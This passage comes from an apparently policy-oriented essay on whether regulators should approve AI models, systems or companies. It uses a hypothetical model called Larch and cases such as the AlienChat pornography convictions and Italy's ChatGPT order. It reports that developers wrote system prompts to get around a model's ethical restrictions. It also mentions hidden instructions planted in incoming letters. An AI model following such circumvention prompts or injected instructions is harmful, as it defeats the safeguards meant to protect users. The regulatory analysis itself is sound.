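An order against one part of an AI system can leave another part on sale. Sun and colleagues describe the US settlement with Clearview AI, whose facial recognition system used photographs taken from websites. The settlement stopped Clearview from giving most private companies access to its database of faces, but the company could still sell the algorithm without the database. A suspension notice for Larch would likewise have to specify whether it covered the weights, the hosted service or both.

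### The AlienChat convictions

The case of the Chinese companion app AlienChat shows how hard it is to assign responsibility after harm has happened. Its developers connected the app to foreign language models without a security assessment or registration, according to Yicai's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*. Neither the models nor the app had been approved, so no approval specified who was supposed to prevent sexual content.

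In September 2025, a Shanghai district court convicted two developers of an AI chatbot app of producing obscene material for profit. It found that they had written and modified system prompts to get around the model's ethical restrictions. The app had 116,000 registered users when police detained the developers in April 2024. The South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports that 3,618 of 12,495 chats sampled from 150 paying users, or 29%, included obscene material.

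One line of the prompt told the model to expect "explicit sexual content". The defence argued that the prompt was meant to make the model more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs, and that the foreign models already tended to give pornographic answers.

The prompt and the model could both have contributed, and an experiment could estimate how much. Testers would send the same user messages to the same model with and without the disputed prompt. If adding the prompt raised the share of obscene replies from 5% to 29%, the prompt would account for most of them, but if the share rose from 25% to 29%, the model would have produced most of them anyway. A defence lawyer asked the appeal court to consider such an experiment, according to 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026). In May 2026, the court heard from an expert it had found on its own, mainly on whether the model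 had obvious defects.

On December 3, the appeal court left the two developers' sentences of four years and 18 months unchanged but convicted them of "producing and disseminating" obscene material. *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026) reports that prosecutors had originally charged them with disseminating it. The distinction matters because the trial court based its finding that they had produced the material largely on their changes to the prompts.

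Under layered approval, the model certificate would have recorded how often the model gave such answers without safeguards, and the system certificate would have identified the prompt. The court would still have had to decide whether the developers were guilty, but with test results from before the dispute.

Another Chinese court based its decision on control. In Yuyao, six people built a service that bypassed a model's safety restrictions to produce sexual text and images. They pointed out that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users acted within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output (法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026)). Control is also a sensible basis for dividing certificates, because a company can correct only the parts it controls.

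### The Italian order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, complained partly about a model, but its remedies changed the service. It blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. In April, its announcement *ChatGPT* (2023) made the service's return conditional on measures concerning transparency, people's rights over their data and the legal basis for training on that data.

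OpenAI introduced an online opt-out form, expanded its privacy policy and added a "welcome back" page linking to it, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The service returned that month. An opt-out affects only later training, and Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI never publicly clarified whether it had removed or isolated the personal data it had already used.

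The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for using personal data in training without an adequate legal basis. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court annulled the entire decision in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, without examining the alleged violations.

OpenAI ran both the model and the service, so the Garante had only one company to deal with. If the same complaint arose about Larch's training data, an order against the insurer might lead it to improve the privacy notice for Larch Claims, but only the developer could retrain Larch. With layered approval, the regulator could attach the order to the model certificate. The regulator could set a deadline for retraining and, until then, require every product built on Larch to filter out personal details of people who had objected.

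### Gaps, costs and bundles

Dividing an approval can lead each company to assume that the other has dealt with a danger. Larch's developer might expect the insurer to remove hidden instructions from incoming letters, while the insurer expects the model to ignore them. Sun and colleagues accept that companies can divide responsibilities by contract, as long as an identifiable company bears each obligation. A regulator could require this by refusing a system certificate until a named company was responsible for each known danger.

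The regulator could make the company that offers the finished product responsible for dangers nobody has listed, since only that company sees all the parts together. This would be hard on small companies. AlienChat's defence lawyer similarly complained that the law demanded a lot from a start-up, "especially since we didn't develop the base model". It would be fairer to keep the model's developer responsible for any failure of the model within the conditions the developer had tested, even a kind of failure it had not expected.

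Layered approval can also cost more than approving each product as a whole. Suppose there are *M* models, *K* classes of system and *P* combinations in use. A full examination costs one unit, and checking that a certified model suits a certified class costs *c*. Layered approval is cheaper if

M + K + cP < P.

With 10 models, 40 classes, 200 combinations and *c* = 0.25, divided approval takes 100 units of work instead of 200. With only 50 combinations, it takes 62.5 instead of 50. Any reduction in work therefore depends on many companies reusing the same models, and on the joint checks being much shorter than full examinations.

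Some of the duplication comes from laws outside AI certification. Nannini and colleagues map eight other EU laws that can apply to an agent alongside the AI Act, including laws on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability. An AI regulator could reduce the burden by accepting evidence already prepared under one of these laws, such as a security test of a company's payment system.

A developer might try to avoid the division by selling the weights, filters and system prompt together and calling the whole package a model. Sun and colleagues argue that packaging doesn't change what the parts are, and that a company selling such a bundle should keep its duties as a model provider. They also support a proposal that providers define their models' boundaries in their documentation.

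For a product such as Larch Chat, where one company makes everything, the regulator could accept a single application but list the weights and safeguards separately. If the developer later sold the weights without the filters, the buyer could see which test results no longer applied, which would not be possible with only one set of results for the whole product.

### Approving the company instead

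Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these boundaries by regulating the companies at the frontier. In their sample wording, the law would apply to a developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They leave open what the law would require, which could range from disclosure to constant supervision like that of nuclear plants.

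They call the model a "leaky abstraction" because much of the risk comes from scaffolding, computing power used after training, and combinations of models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, could outperform many frontier models at coding, although it almost certainly fell below the training threshold in SB 1047. Other risks don't come from a model's properties and so wouldn't appear on Larch's data sheet. A spy might steal a valuable algorithm, an employee might sabotage safety-critical systems, or managers might quietly abolish an internal safety procedure.

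Their approach also makes it less important to decide when a changed model becomes a new one, a problem for which layered approval has no equally simple answer. A developer would report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the systems it was training, storing or using. Between these reports, it would also report major decisions, whether it described them as releasing a new model or changing an old one.

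Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the company's processes can quickly make a safe product dangerous. A medicine's maker usually can't make it riskier once it has left the factory. The comparison with banks is convincing for Larch Chat, which the developer can alter at any time. A downloaded copy of Larch is more like the medicine, because the developer's later conduct doesn't change it.

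The main weakness they acknowledge is that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and they have no "very good answer" for regulating those. They also recognise that companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but think courts and regulators could deal with this, as they do in banking and labour law. They don't rule out additional rules for models or uses.

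A company licence alone would not identify the approved version of Larch. An inspector could confirm that the developer had permission to operate, but would have no reference hash to compare with the weights on the developer's servers. The insurer would probably spend far too little on AI research to need a licence, so Larch Claims, its adapter and its filters would have no approval. The same would be true of the small firm that connected Larch to hacking tools.

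If the only approval belonged to the company, suspending it for a fault in Larch Code could also stop Larch Chat and the developer's safety research. To stop only the coding agent, the regulator would have to identify it in the order. Ball and Ramakrishnan would let developers draw the boundaries between their own models, provided an up-to-date public description of intended behaviour covered each one. A licensing authority could accept the developer's definition of "Larch", but it would have to record the files' hashes to stop the developer from changing what the name referred to.
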